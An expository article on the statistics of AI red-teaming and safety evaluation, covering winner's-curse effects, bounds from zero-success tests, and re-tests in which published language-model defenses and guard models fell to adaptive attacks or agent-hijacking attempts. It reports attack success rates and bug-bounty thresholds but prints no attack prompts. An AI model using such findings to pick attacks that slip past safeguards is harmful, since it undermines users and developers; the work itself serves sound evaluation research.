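*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), a study of a language model playing a game, describes a controlled way to test a proposed fix for a single failure. The researchers restore a recorded game to a chosen point, then let the model continue ten times with the fix and ten times without it. They write down beforehand what will count as an improvement. Ten runs on each side can detect only large effects. If the model never finishes the level without the fix, it must finish it at least five times with the fix for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

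### Published before-and-after tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a before-and-after test on difficult prompts from real conversations. OpenAI built the test around cases in which its existing models had responded badly, and this kind of selection creates the illusion of improvement. But for the "before" scores, it used results from the latest versions of its older models instead of their original failures.

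Running the prompts a second time made a large difference. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists results for nine categories of disallowed content. GPT-5.2, the previous model, gave disallowed answers to between 0% and 19% of the prompts, depending on the category. If OpenAI had used every original failure as the baseline, GPT-5.2 would have seemed to fix at least four-fifths of the failures in every category, and nobody could have told how much of that was luck.

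The control doesn't make the prompts representative, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't reflect ordinary use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared the results with the rates in actual ChatGPT conversations after release. These are five of the nine categories:

| Category | Disallowed answers to difficult prompts, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Disallowed answers per 100,000 in actual use, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
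|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |
| Violence | 9.1% to 16.9% | 11.4 to 13.7 |
| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |

The system card describes the improvements on non-violent wrongdoing and self-harm as statistically significant. Results on the difficult prompts had suggested that the rates would fall by 100% and 72%, respectively, but in actual use they fell by 14% and 26%.

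Over three successive releases, the rate in actual use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them. Williams and colleagues got 12 right with a different method, in which the new model writes the next response in a representative sample of recent conversations. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model scored zero and the test could not predict any change. Without that category, the difficult prompts got 7 out of 10 right and the other method got 9, a much less convincing difference.

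Re-running the old model removes the luck, but the saved prompts still target that model's weak points. Suppose a new model is as safe as the old one on the 1,000 prompts, but its weak points are unrelated to the old model's. On the 110 saved prompts, the old model would score 18% and the new one 11%, a false improvement of 40%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* rules out testing models that helped create its attacks because of the same concern. To avoid this bias, testers need prompts that they did not choose for beating either model.

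OpenAI's difficult prompts show no clear sign of this bias. Across all 27 comparisons that Williams and colleagues list, including those with small changes, the prompts gave the wrong direction of change in eight. In five of those eight, they made the newer model look worse than it turned out to be.

Data from the hijacking competition put an upper limit on the bias. Dziemian and colleagues ran their saved attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had taken part, and on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one. The organisers had saved at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks were saved because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, the remaining attacks succeeded on it at least 36% of the time. Those remaining attacks succeeded at most 19%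 of the time on the newer model. Most of the difference between the models therefore can't come from selecting attacks that had beaten the older one.

Re-running the old model also reveals errors caused by the test setup. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from when it was in use, then compared the results with its record in live use. Their worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Based on the re-run, most of their largest errors, including this one, appeared to come from differences between the test setup and the live product. A developer who compared live failures before a patch with laboratory runs after it could see a large improvement that came only from the change of setting.

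### When one success is enough

A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and sometimes that is enough. If a developer claims that an agent can never send a customer's data to a stranger, one confirmed case refutes the claim, however rarely it happens. A person or a reliable automatic check should confirm that the failure really happened.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tests how well AI agents find security holes in mobile apps. Each agent gets two attempts under each set of conditions, and the case counts as a success if a program confirms that either attack triggered a vulnerability. Of the 77 successful cases, 47 succeeded both times and 30 only once, so about 76% of successful attempts were paired with another success. In 42 of the 44 pairs of successes that the researchers could compare, both attempts had found the same vulnerability. The vulnerability is still there when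 an agent fails to exploit it again, so a developer should fix it after one success.

A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that one refusal does not rule out a harmful response to the same request later. Even ten refusals in a row are not conclusive, since a prompt with a 20% chance of success will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. A tester needs about 300 failures and no successes to show with 95% confidence that a prompt's chance of success is below 1%.

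Testers need success rates to compare attacks, measure a patch or decide which problem to fix first. OpenAI (2026) requires one in its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting problems. A reported method of hijacking an agent with hidden text has to work at least 50% of the time. The announcement doesn't specify how many runs that takes, and with few runs the winner's curse applies again, because weaker attacks can pass by luck. A hijack with a true success rate of 30% will work at least five times in 15% of ten-run tests. A researcher who tests 20 such hijacks this way can expect about three to pass, so OpenAI would have to rerun reported hijacks to find out which ones qualify.

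A 50% rule may be sensible for sorting reports, but it is a poor safety standard. An agent that reads 1,000 malicious emails, each with a 1% chance of hijacking it, will be hijacked about ten times.

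## Defenses that looked best until they were tested harder

Chance makes the top-ranked defense look safer than it is, because the top rank goes to the lowest measured attack success rate (ASR). If ten defenses all have a true ASR of 5% and each faces 100 requests, there is about a 31% chance that at least one has a measured ASR of 1% or lower.

Such a score understates the true rate by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and a weak defense almost never gets a perfect score by chance. A defense that lets through 10% of attacks has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of stopping 100 in a row. Even if researchers tested a thousand such defenses, the chance that any of them stopped all 100 would be only 3%.

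### What a score of zero rules out

If a defense has a true ASR of p and faces n independent requests, the chance that it stops all of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to a chosen error level α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Solving for p gives

1 − α^(1/n)

If none of 100 requests succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true ASR is 2.95%. Doctors estimate the same bound with the shortcut 3/n, the rule of three, when a trial of n patients finds no cases of a side effect. To rule out a true ASR of 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 requests without a success.

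*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the security company apisec's research lab, applies this arithmetic to public safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the true rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Testers would need 2,995 requests to cut that chance to 5%.

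These bounds are too low for a defense that testers picked because it scored zero. A simple correction is to divide α by the number of defenses they compared. With ten defenses, the bound for a score of zero out of 100 rises from 2.95% to 5.2%, and ruling out a true ASR of 1% takes 528 requests instead of 299.

Similar requests provide less evidence than independent ones, and the formula for judges with correlated errors also corrects for this. If AdvBench's 520 requests came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, they would provide about as much evidence as 274 independent requests. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it matters.

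Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were bad. The result therefore puts the share of vulnerable prompts between 0.3% and 3.1%, but it can't show how often a user would get a bad response.

Even a correct bound covers only one attempt, and repeated attempts raise the risk. For tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on how much progress a failure erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that failed all ten tests at each of the four steps of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts at individual steps in real use before its chance of finishing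 the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress, the number is only 10.

### Falls too large for chance

When a medical trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked. The bounds above account only for the number of tests. Many published defenses looked strong because the original tests weren't thorough enough, then failed under harder ones.

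The longest record of such defenses comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Attackers try to make them fail with small changes to the input. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found all 13 weaker than claimed. Nearly all the original papers had already reported attacks designed for their own defense. The developers of 12 defenses acknowledged the results, and the developers of the other did not reply.

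Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They did not pick them for being weak, and they reported on every one they chose. None survived, so the formula for zero successes applies here too. If the 13 were a random sample, we could say with 95% confidence that at most 21% of such defenses would have held up. They were not, so this is only a rough guide.

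In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 language-model defenses they tested. For most of the 12, the originally reported rates were near zero.

Chance can't explain a change from near 0% to 90%. A defense with a true ASR of 90% would stop ten requests in a row only once in ten billion tests. A lenient judge is also unlikely to explain the change, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. The original scores may have been accurate for the attacks the developers tried, but those attacks were too weak. The later attackers also put in far more effort, so the two ASRs measure different things, as scores from one try and from 392 do. For a defense, the limited effort in the first test is still a flaw, because real attackers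 can keep trying.

Chance would also produce a different pattern across a whole ranking, with the bottom improving as the top declined. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, published enough results to check for this pattern. They ran the same four attacks on 49 image classifiers from recent papers and measured the share of images that each still labelled correctly. For 48 of the 49, the share was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. The table groups the 25 classifiers that faced the most common version of the test, and higher scores are better.

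| Rank by published score | Average published score | Average score on re-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| 6 to 10 | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| 11 to 15 | 51.4% | 48.7% |
| 16 to 20 | 45.6% | 41.7% |
| 21 to 25 | 30.6% | 13.8% |

The published leader fell from 68.7% to 36.5% in the re-test, and from first place to 17th. The bottom five lost 17 points instead of improving. Sampling error was small, because the re-test used all 10,000 test images, giving a standard error of about half a point. Some developers had used fewer images, but even 1,000 would give a standard error of only 1.6 points. A fall of a few points is less serious, because the re-test counted an image as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeded.

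### When the test attacks suit the leader least

Nine of these 25 classifiers lost more than 10 points. If large losses were unrelated to published rank, about two of the nine would have been in the published top five, but four were. The other member of the top five, published at 62.5%, scored 59.5% on the re-test, the highest score of the 25.

A ranking built on weak attacks tends to produce this pattern. A defense can rank first because it is strong, or because the test attacks happen to be poorly suited to it. Suppose a capable attacker would succeed on 50% of requests against each of nine defenses and 60% against a tenth. If the test attacks succeed on 40% of requests against each of the nine but only 5% against the tenth, the tenth ranks first by 35 points even though it is the weakest.

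A confirmation test with the same attacks would repeat the error. On 10,000 fresh requests, the tenth defense would again score about 5%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. That estimate would be very precise, but it would measure performance against the wrong attacks. The tester could find the problem only by using different attacks, preferably from people trying to beat this particular defense.

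Sampling error can make a defense look better or worse, but weak attacks can only make it look better, provided the judge is accurate. Averaging the results of several weak attacks therefore doesn't remove this bias. The highest ASR that any attack achieves is usually a better guide than the average. Picking the highest brings back a small winner's curse in the attacker's favor, but enough requests will make it negligible.

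Even a strong set of attacks can become a poor test if developers design their defenses around it. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used the four attacks from the re-test as the standard for a public leaderboard, which has ranked more than 120 classifiers. They also invite outsiders to submit results from attacks tailored to a specific defense, to keep new defenses from adapting too closely to the four standard attacks.

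A similar problem may affect guard models, which screen requests for signs of harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones, fifth of the nine guards listed. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't account for the drop.

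Young suspects that the public prompts were in the guard's training data but says this can't be proved. The new prompts may simply have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to get past guards. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard could reasonably allow it.

The change in the mix of prompts exaggerates some of the other falls in accuracy. Accuracy counts correct decisions on both harmful and harmless prompts, and harmless prompts make up about 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts. If it had caught the same share of the harmful new ones, the change in mix alone would have lowered its accuracy from 51% to 27%, close to its actual score of 25%. Qwen3Guard did about equally well on harmful and harmless public prompts,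 so the mix can't explain its fall. The two guards that did best on the new prompts also made the most mistakes on harmless ones, so their lead may partly come from blocking too much.

A guard's rank can also depend on its task. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle? (2025)* measured how often guards changed their verdicts when the researchers added retrieved documents to the text. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard when screening requests but the least stable when screening answers.

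A short test may not separate defenses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had AI attackers try to manipulate three leading models in 21 scenarios. When they counted only the attacker's first message, the attack success rates were between 0% and 1%, so the models were practically tied. Over 15 rounds, in which the attacker could learn from earlier failures, the rates ranged from 8.3% to 19.0%. The rise may come mainly from the extra tries rather than from learning, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

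The longer test revealed differences between the models, but their order varied by scenario. Agreement among the rankings from the 21 scenarios was only 0.21, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate overall, at 8.3%, compared with 11.1% for GPT-5.4. In one scenario, however, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Opus would be a poor choice for a company whose product resembled that scenario, despite its overall ranking.

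### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur calculates how far a clean result should change a tester's mind about whether a system is risky or acceptable. Write q₁ for the chance that one trial produces harm if the system is risky, and q₀ for the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent trials without harm, the tester should multiply the odds that the system is risky by the likelihood ratio

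[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose a risky system gives a harmful response to 1% of requests and an acceptable system does so for 0.5%. A test of 520 requests with no harmful responses then multiplies the odds that the system is risky by 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by 0.77, so the tester has learned very little. Clean results are therefore least informative about rare harms, including catastrophic ones.

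A perfect score also means less than its place in a ranking suggests. At the higher pair of rates, a single harmful response in 520 would still multiply the odds that the system is risky by 0.15, because a risky system would have produced about five. Zero failures and one failure are both evidence of safety, and differ little in strength. At the lower pair of rates, one failure is evidence of risk, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

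The formula also shows why a high ASR doesn't make an attack a good test. For a skilled red-teamer who adapts to each response, one trial is a whole campaign, however many messages it contains. Kaur gives invented examples of campaigns that all succeed against 90% of risky systems:

| Success against risky systems | Success against acceptable systems | Failed campaigns | Factor by which the odds of risk fall |
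|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 (no change) |

One failure by the first kind of campaign is better evidence than five by the second, but a ranking by ASR against risky systems would place them all equally. Someone choosing an attack to compare defenses therefore also needs to know how often it beats good ones, since an attack that beats every defense can't show which is better. That rate depends on which defenses count as acceptable. If a defense is supposed to withstand expert attackers and they beat it 85% of the time, it may not be acceptable.

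Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a test on a system already known to be vulnerable. Developers often have such systems but almost never report the results of testing them. A clean result means little if the same attacks would also have failed against the vulnerable system.

Kaur acknowledges assuming that the control resembles the real target. An undefended model would be a poor control for a new defense, because attacks could succeed against it almost every time and still fail against the defense for reasons that a better attacker could overcome. The test would then have a high q₁ despite being too weak. A defense of similar design that someone has already beaten would be a more demanding control.

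apisec sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that skilled testing can be worth more than a larger benchmark. The formula doesn't depend on that interest, and readers can check it for themselves. The harm rates in the examples are assumptions, however, and q₀ is especially hard to measure, because it requires a system that testers already know to be acceptable.

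## What happened when machine-learning rankings were measured again

Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, scores every entry twice, on a public and a private part of a randomly split test set. During a competition, participants see only their public scores, which they can use to improve their next submission. When it ends, Kaggle reveals the private scores and uses them to pick the winner. As *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains, the public ranking lists each participant's highest-scoring submission, so ranks reflect luck as well as skill. If luck or tuning to the public items had raised the public scores much, the private scores would be clearly lower.

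### Most large rankings held up

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 percentage points, and scores rose about as often as they fell. Even among the top 10% of submissions, public scores usually overstated private scores by less than 1 point, if at all. The busiest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 test items in each of the public and private sets.

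Five competitions had larger falls, and all five had unusual tests. One did not split its items at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items, which is about the size of many red-teaming tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10,000 items.

They deliberately did not study changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores can change places by chance. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an example, a competition with almost 2,000 participants to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data. The public leader, whose team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, finished eighth. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner's first place was secure, but second and third could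 have changed places.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was a standard test for image classifiers for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to collect 10,000 new photographs and re-tested dozens of classifiers. Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed. The original leader dropped to third place, and its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new leader, previously fourth, also scored 72.2% on the new photographs when rounded to one decimal place.

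A straight line predicted the new accuracies well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Regression to the mean would lower the leaders' scores more than the others', giving a slope below 1 when new scores are plotted against old ones. Here the better classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than the rest, and the slope on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, was 1.69. The newest classifiers tended to lose the least, even though their developers had had the most time to tune them to the old test.

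### Why large tests and similar competitors protect a ranking

The original ImageNet test had 50,000 photographs, so a classifier with the average accuracy of about 76% had a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%. Because these differences were so much larger than the errors, the reliability of the scores was close to 1, and regression to the mean would be almost zero.

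The classifiers also made many of the same mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 of them in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Those shared mistakes cancel out of the gap between two scores. If two classifiers are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the n photographs, the standard error of the gap is

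√(d/n)

With d at 15%, the standard error is 0.17 points. Independent mistakes would make it 0.27.

If all 66 classifiers had been equally good, the top score would have overstated the winner's true accuracy by about 0.3 points. If the test had used 50 photographs instead of 50,000, the overstatement would have been about 9 points. The size of the test therefore did far more than the similarity of the classifiers to protect the ranking.

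In theory, years of tuning could still have seriously distorted the scores. If developers fix k models before seeing any results on a test of n images, the largest error among the models' scores grows roughly as √(log k / n). If they use earlier scores to design later models, it can grow as fast as √(k/n). For 500 models and 50,000 images, that is about 1 percentage point in the first case and 10 in the second. The new ImageNet test showed no sign of the larger effect. Mania and colleagues argue that the models' similarity is part of the reason, since 500 variations on the same few designs give developers far fewer than 500 separate chances to fit the quirks of a test.

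### Close leaders and small tests

A test accurate to within a point can still fail to identify the best method if the leaders are half a point apart. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, looked for this problem in eight Kaggle competitions on medical images. They measured how widely the difference between public and private scores varied among entries, which they called the evaluation noise, and compared it with the gap between the winner and the entry at the top-10% mark.

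The noise was larger than the gap in five competitions. In a sixth, scores fell from the public test to the private one by more than the gap. Only two winners were ahead by more than the noise. This measure slightly overstates the noise that affects who wins, because it includes errors in both scores and only the private score decides the winner. But the gap covers a tenth of the field, and neighbouring entries at the top are even closer together.

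Varoquaux and Cheplygina compiled 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and related conditions. Studies with more patients tended to report lower accuracy. The winner's curse would produce this pattern if researchers published their best results, because chance affects scores more in small tests. Larger studies may also have included a more varied mix of patients, which makes diagnosis harder.

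By then, researchers had questioned how much a winning score meant. Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) argued in *Winner's Curse?* that machine learning was producing new results faster than it was improving its standards of evidence. Their short position paper gave examples where this had slowed progress and discussed the incentives behind it. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argued that many factors besides a method's quality affect which method ranks highest. Neither paper established how much a typical winning score was inflated.

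In 2026, Xu and colleagues measured the effect directly for language models. They randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. On average across the benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.4 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 points for the models in second to fifth place. Halving the test size exaggerates the error by a factor of about √2, so the leader's score on the full benchmarks would be off by about 1.7 points.

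Xu and colleagues estimate an overstatement of only 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks, but 3.1 and 3.9 points on the two with 50 tasks each. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, they could not separate the leader from at least one other model. On a telecom customer-service test, one model was clearly ahead with only 114 tasks, so a small test can identify a winner if the lead is large enough.

These estimates cover only the choice of tasks and leave out changes from generating new answers or running the judge again, both of which matter in red teaming.

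Other rankings have been just as uncertain at the top. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) reports a contest to detect false statements by models that describe images, in which the leading English-language team had a 95% interval from 1st to 10th place. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports a re-test of a search benchmark whose public ranking used 5,793 queries. On 45 private queries, the public leader's expected rank was third or fourth, depending on the measure. With so few private queries, much of that change could be chance.

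### Two votes and 27 private versions

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. The site then gives each model a score θ so that the chance of model i beating model j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In one collection of 57,477 votes, they needed to remove only two, both losses by the runner-up to models ranked 43rd and 45th. This means that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were practically tied. It doesn't mean that the ranking is unstable from day to day, because removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

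Changing the leader on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert voters, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that better questions and voters made the leader harder to change. But MT-bench compared only six models, so the top models may have been further apart.

Developers can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The site allowed developers to withhold the scores of versions they did not release. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

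To see how much luck could contribute, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Chance often produces a gap of this size, which is 1.1 standard errors. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors and probably reflects some real difference.

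Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the gain from luck is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points per version. With that error, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 10 points. The two identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points, which would raise the gain to about 22. The gain therefore depends heavily on how many votes each version had received when the developer chose.

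Arena also said that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If it pools old and new votes, however, the gain shrinks only gradually. Adding 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000 would cut an 11-point gain to 6.6 points, whereas using only the new votes would remove it at once. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes.

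*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in Arena's defense, fairly distinguishes picking a lucky version from picking a better one. Benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model, and a real advantage will appear again in a re-test. But that advantage may be limited to that kind of test. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Arena's site, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to Arena's own ranking.

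The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who develops 27 versions of an attack and publishes the best. If all 27 are equally good and each measured ASR has a standard error of 5 points (as it does with 100 requests and a true ASR of 50%), the published ASR will be about 10 points too high.

### Luck, harder items and items seen in training

A leader's score can fall on a new test because it was lucky the first time, because the new items are harder, or because the model saw the old items in training. Recht and colleagues break the fall into parts. Let S be the old test and D the wider population of items it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test. Then the old score minus the new score is

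(score on S − true rate on D) + (true rate on D − true rate on D′) + (true rate on D′ − score on S′)

The first bracket combines the effect of choosing a model partly for its lucky score with any benefit from training on or tuning to the old items. The middle bracket is the change in difficulty between the tests. The last is sampling error on the new test, which averages zero because nobody used that test to choose the model.

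One model's scores aren't enough to distinguish these causes, but a whole ranking can help. Harder items lower almost every score. Selection on noise lowers scores at the top and raises them at the bottom, leaving the average about the same. Models trained on the original test items score lower on the re-test, wherever they rank.

Suppose the leader falls from 80% to 65% while the average of all the models falls from 60% to 50%. If harder items affect every model equally, they can explain 10 points of the leader's 15-point fall. The other 5 points are the drop in its lead over the average, from 20 points to 15. If the scores have a reliability of 0.9, regression to the mean explains 2 of those 5 points. The remaining 3 could come from other causes, such as training on the old items or, if the new test is small, sampling error.

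Qwen3Guard's large fall in Young's re-test of guard models could be due to harder prompts or to training on the old ones. Testing it on new prompts of the same difficulty as the old ones would separate the two causes, but matching difficulty is hard to do well.

When Recht and colleagues built their new ImageNet test, they wanted photographs as easy to recognise as the originals. They had about ten people judge whether each photograph matched its label, and chose new ones with the same level of agreement as the old. But most of the candidates were less clear than the ImageNet photographs, so a candidate with a high rating was more likely than an original with the same rating to have been rated too high by chance.

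Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping only those that land heads every time. The chosen coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. In the original ratings, agreement averaged 71% for the old photographs and 73% for the new ones. When 40 people rated each photograph again, it averaged 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones.

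After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy. Most of the fall came from regression to the mean in the ratings of the photographs, not in the scores of the classifiers. Red-teamers would have the same problem if they matched new requests to old ones by trying each a few times against the target. If most of the candidate requests are harder to get past the target than the old ones, the chosen ones will turn out harder than they looked.

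### Why red-teaming scores should regress more

Red-teaming scores should fall further when measured again than ImageNet scores did, mainly because the tests are much smaller. The table shows how much the top score overstates the true rate, on average, when ten equally good methods all have a true rate of 50%.

| Test items | Standard error of each score | Overstatement if errors are independent | Overstatement if half the error variance is shared |
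|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Attacks may also share less of their error than image classifiers do. For example, PAIR's three templates together succeeded on almost as many requests as they would have if their successes had been independent. The column for independent errors may therefore be more accurate for some attacks.

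An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same photograph, but an attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. When each request gets one separate try, the usual standard error already includes this randomness. It does not include the luck of an attack that searches once for a single prompt and then uses it on every request, because a lucky search raises all the results together. If luck in the search shifts the results with a standard deviation of 5 points, a test of 500 requests has a standard error of 5.5 points instead of 2.2. Adding requests cannot bring it below 5, so testers would have to repeat the search to reduce it further.

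Judge error adds to the uncertainty. ImageNet scores every classifier against the same labels, but a red-teaming judge may be lenient toward one attack and strict toward another, so a new judge may reorder the ranking. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing experts with crowd workers changed six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points. The order stayed the same, despite a 28% chance that at least one model would change places. Any two models less than 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping.

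The software that runs a test can change the result. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 26 configurations of this software and found that the gaps between models came largely from items whose results depended on the configuration. The top-ranked model was the most sensitive to configuration. A second team that repeats a red-teaming study with its own software could therefore get a different ranking even if it used the same requests.

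The differences between attacks are often much larger than those between leading models, which limits regression to the mean. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, and their published totals imply a reliability of 0.89 on Llama 2, 0.93 on Qwen3 and 0.95 on Vicuna under the StrongREJECT-style judge. DeepInception scored 50% on Qwen3 and would be expected to score about 48% on 50 new requests. AutoDAN, which scored 46%, could still overtake it.

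Changing the target model has a much larger effect. The eight attacks' scores correlate at 0.66 between Llama 2 and Qwen3, 0.34 between Vicuna and Qwen3, and 0.12 between Llama 2 and Vicuna, for an average of 0.37. If the scores are about equally spread out on each model, an attack that leads on one model should keep, on average, a little over a third of its lead on another, compared with about nine-tenths in a repeat on the same model. These correlations are rough because they come from only eight attacks and three models. The drop still matters because red-teamers usually need attacks that work on new models as developers replace old ones.

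## Estimating the winner's true rate: job training programs and online experiments

A tester who knows the reliability of a set of scores can predict how far the winner's score will fall on a re-test. The reliability is usually unknown, so the tester has to estimate it from the same noisy scores. Statisticians worked out how to do this decades ago. Economists and technology companies have since developed further corrections for choosing among job training programs, neighbourhoods and product changes.

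### Deriving shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each score toward the group average. To work out how far, write m for the average true rate of the methods, τ² for the variance of their true rates, and σ² for the variance of the sampling error. Suppose that the estimate keeps a fraction b of each score's distance from the average:

estimate = m + b × (score − m)

This estimate can be wrong in two ways. It drops a fraction 1 − b of the real difference between the method and the average, and it keeps a fraction b of the sampling error. If the errors are unrelated to the true rates, the average squared error is

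(1 − b)² × τ² + b² × σ²

A small b makes the first term large and a large b makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when b equals

B = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

B is the reliability, the true variance divided by the total variance, so a method's shrunken estimate is also its expected score on a re-test. Shrinkage reduces the average squared error from σ² for the raw scores to B × σ², which is half as large when the reliability is 0.5.

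Testers can work out σ² from the number of requests, but they don't know τ². They do know the variance of the scores, which is about τ² + σ², so they can estimate B as

B ≈ 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the scores)

A negative result means the scores are closer together than chance would normally make them. The tester then sets B to zero and gives every method the group average.

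Willard James and Charles Stein proved a surprising result about this kind of estimate in 1961. With enough methods, shrinkage has a lower total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true rates are. "Enough" means at least four when shrinking toward the group average. For K methods with equal standard errors, the James–Stein version of B is

B = 1 − (K − 3) × σ² / (sum of squared distances from the average)

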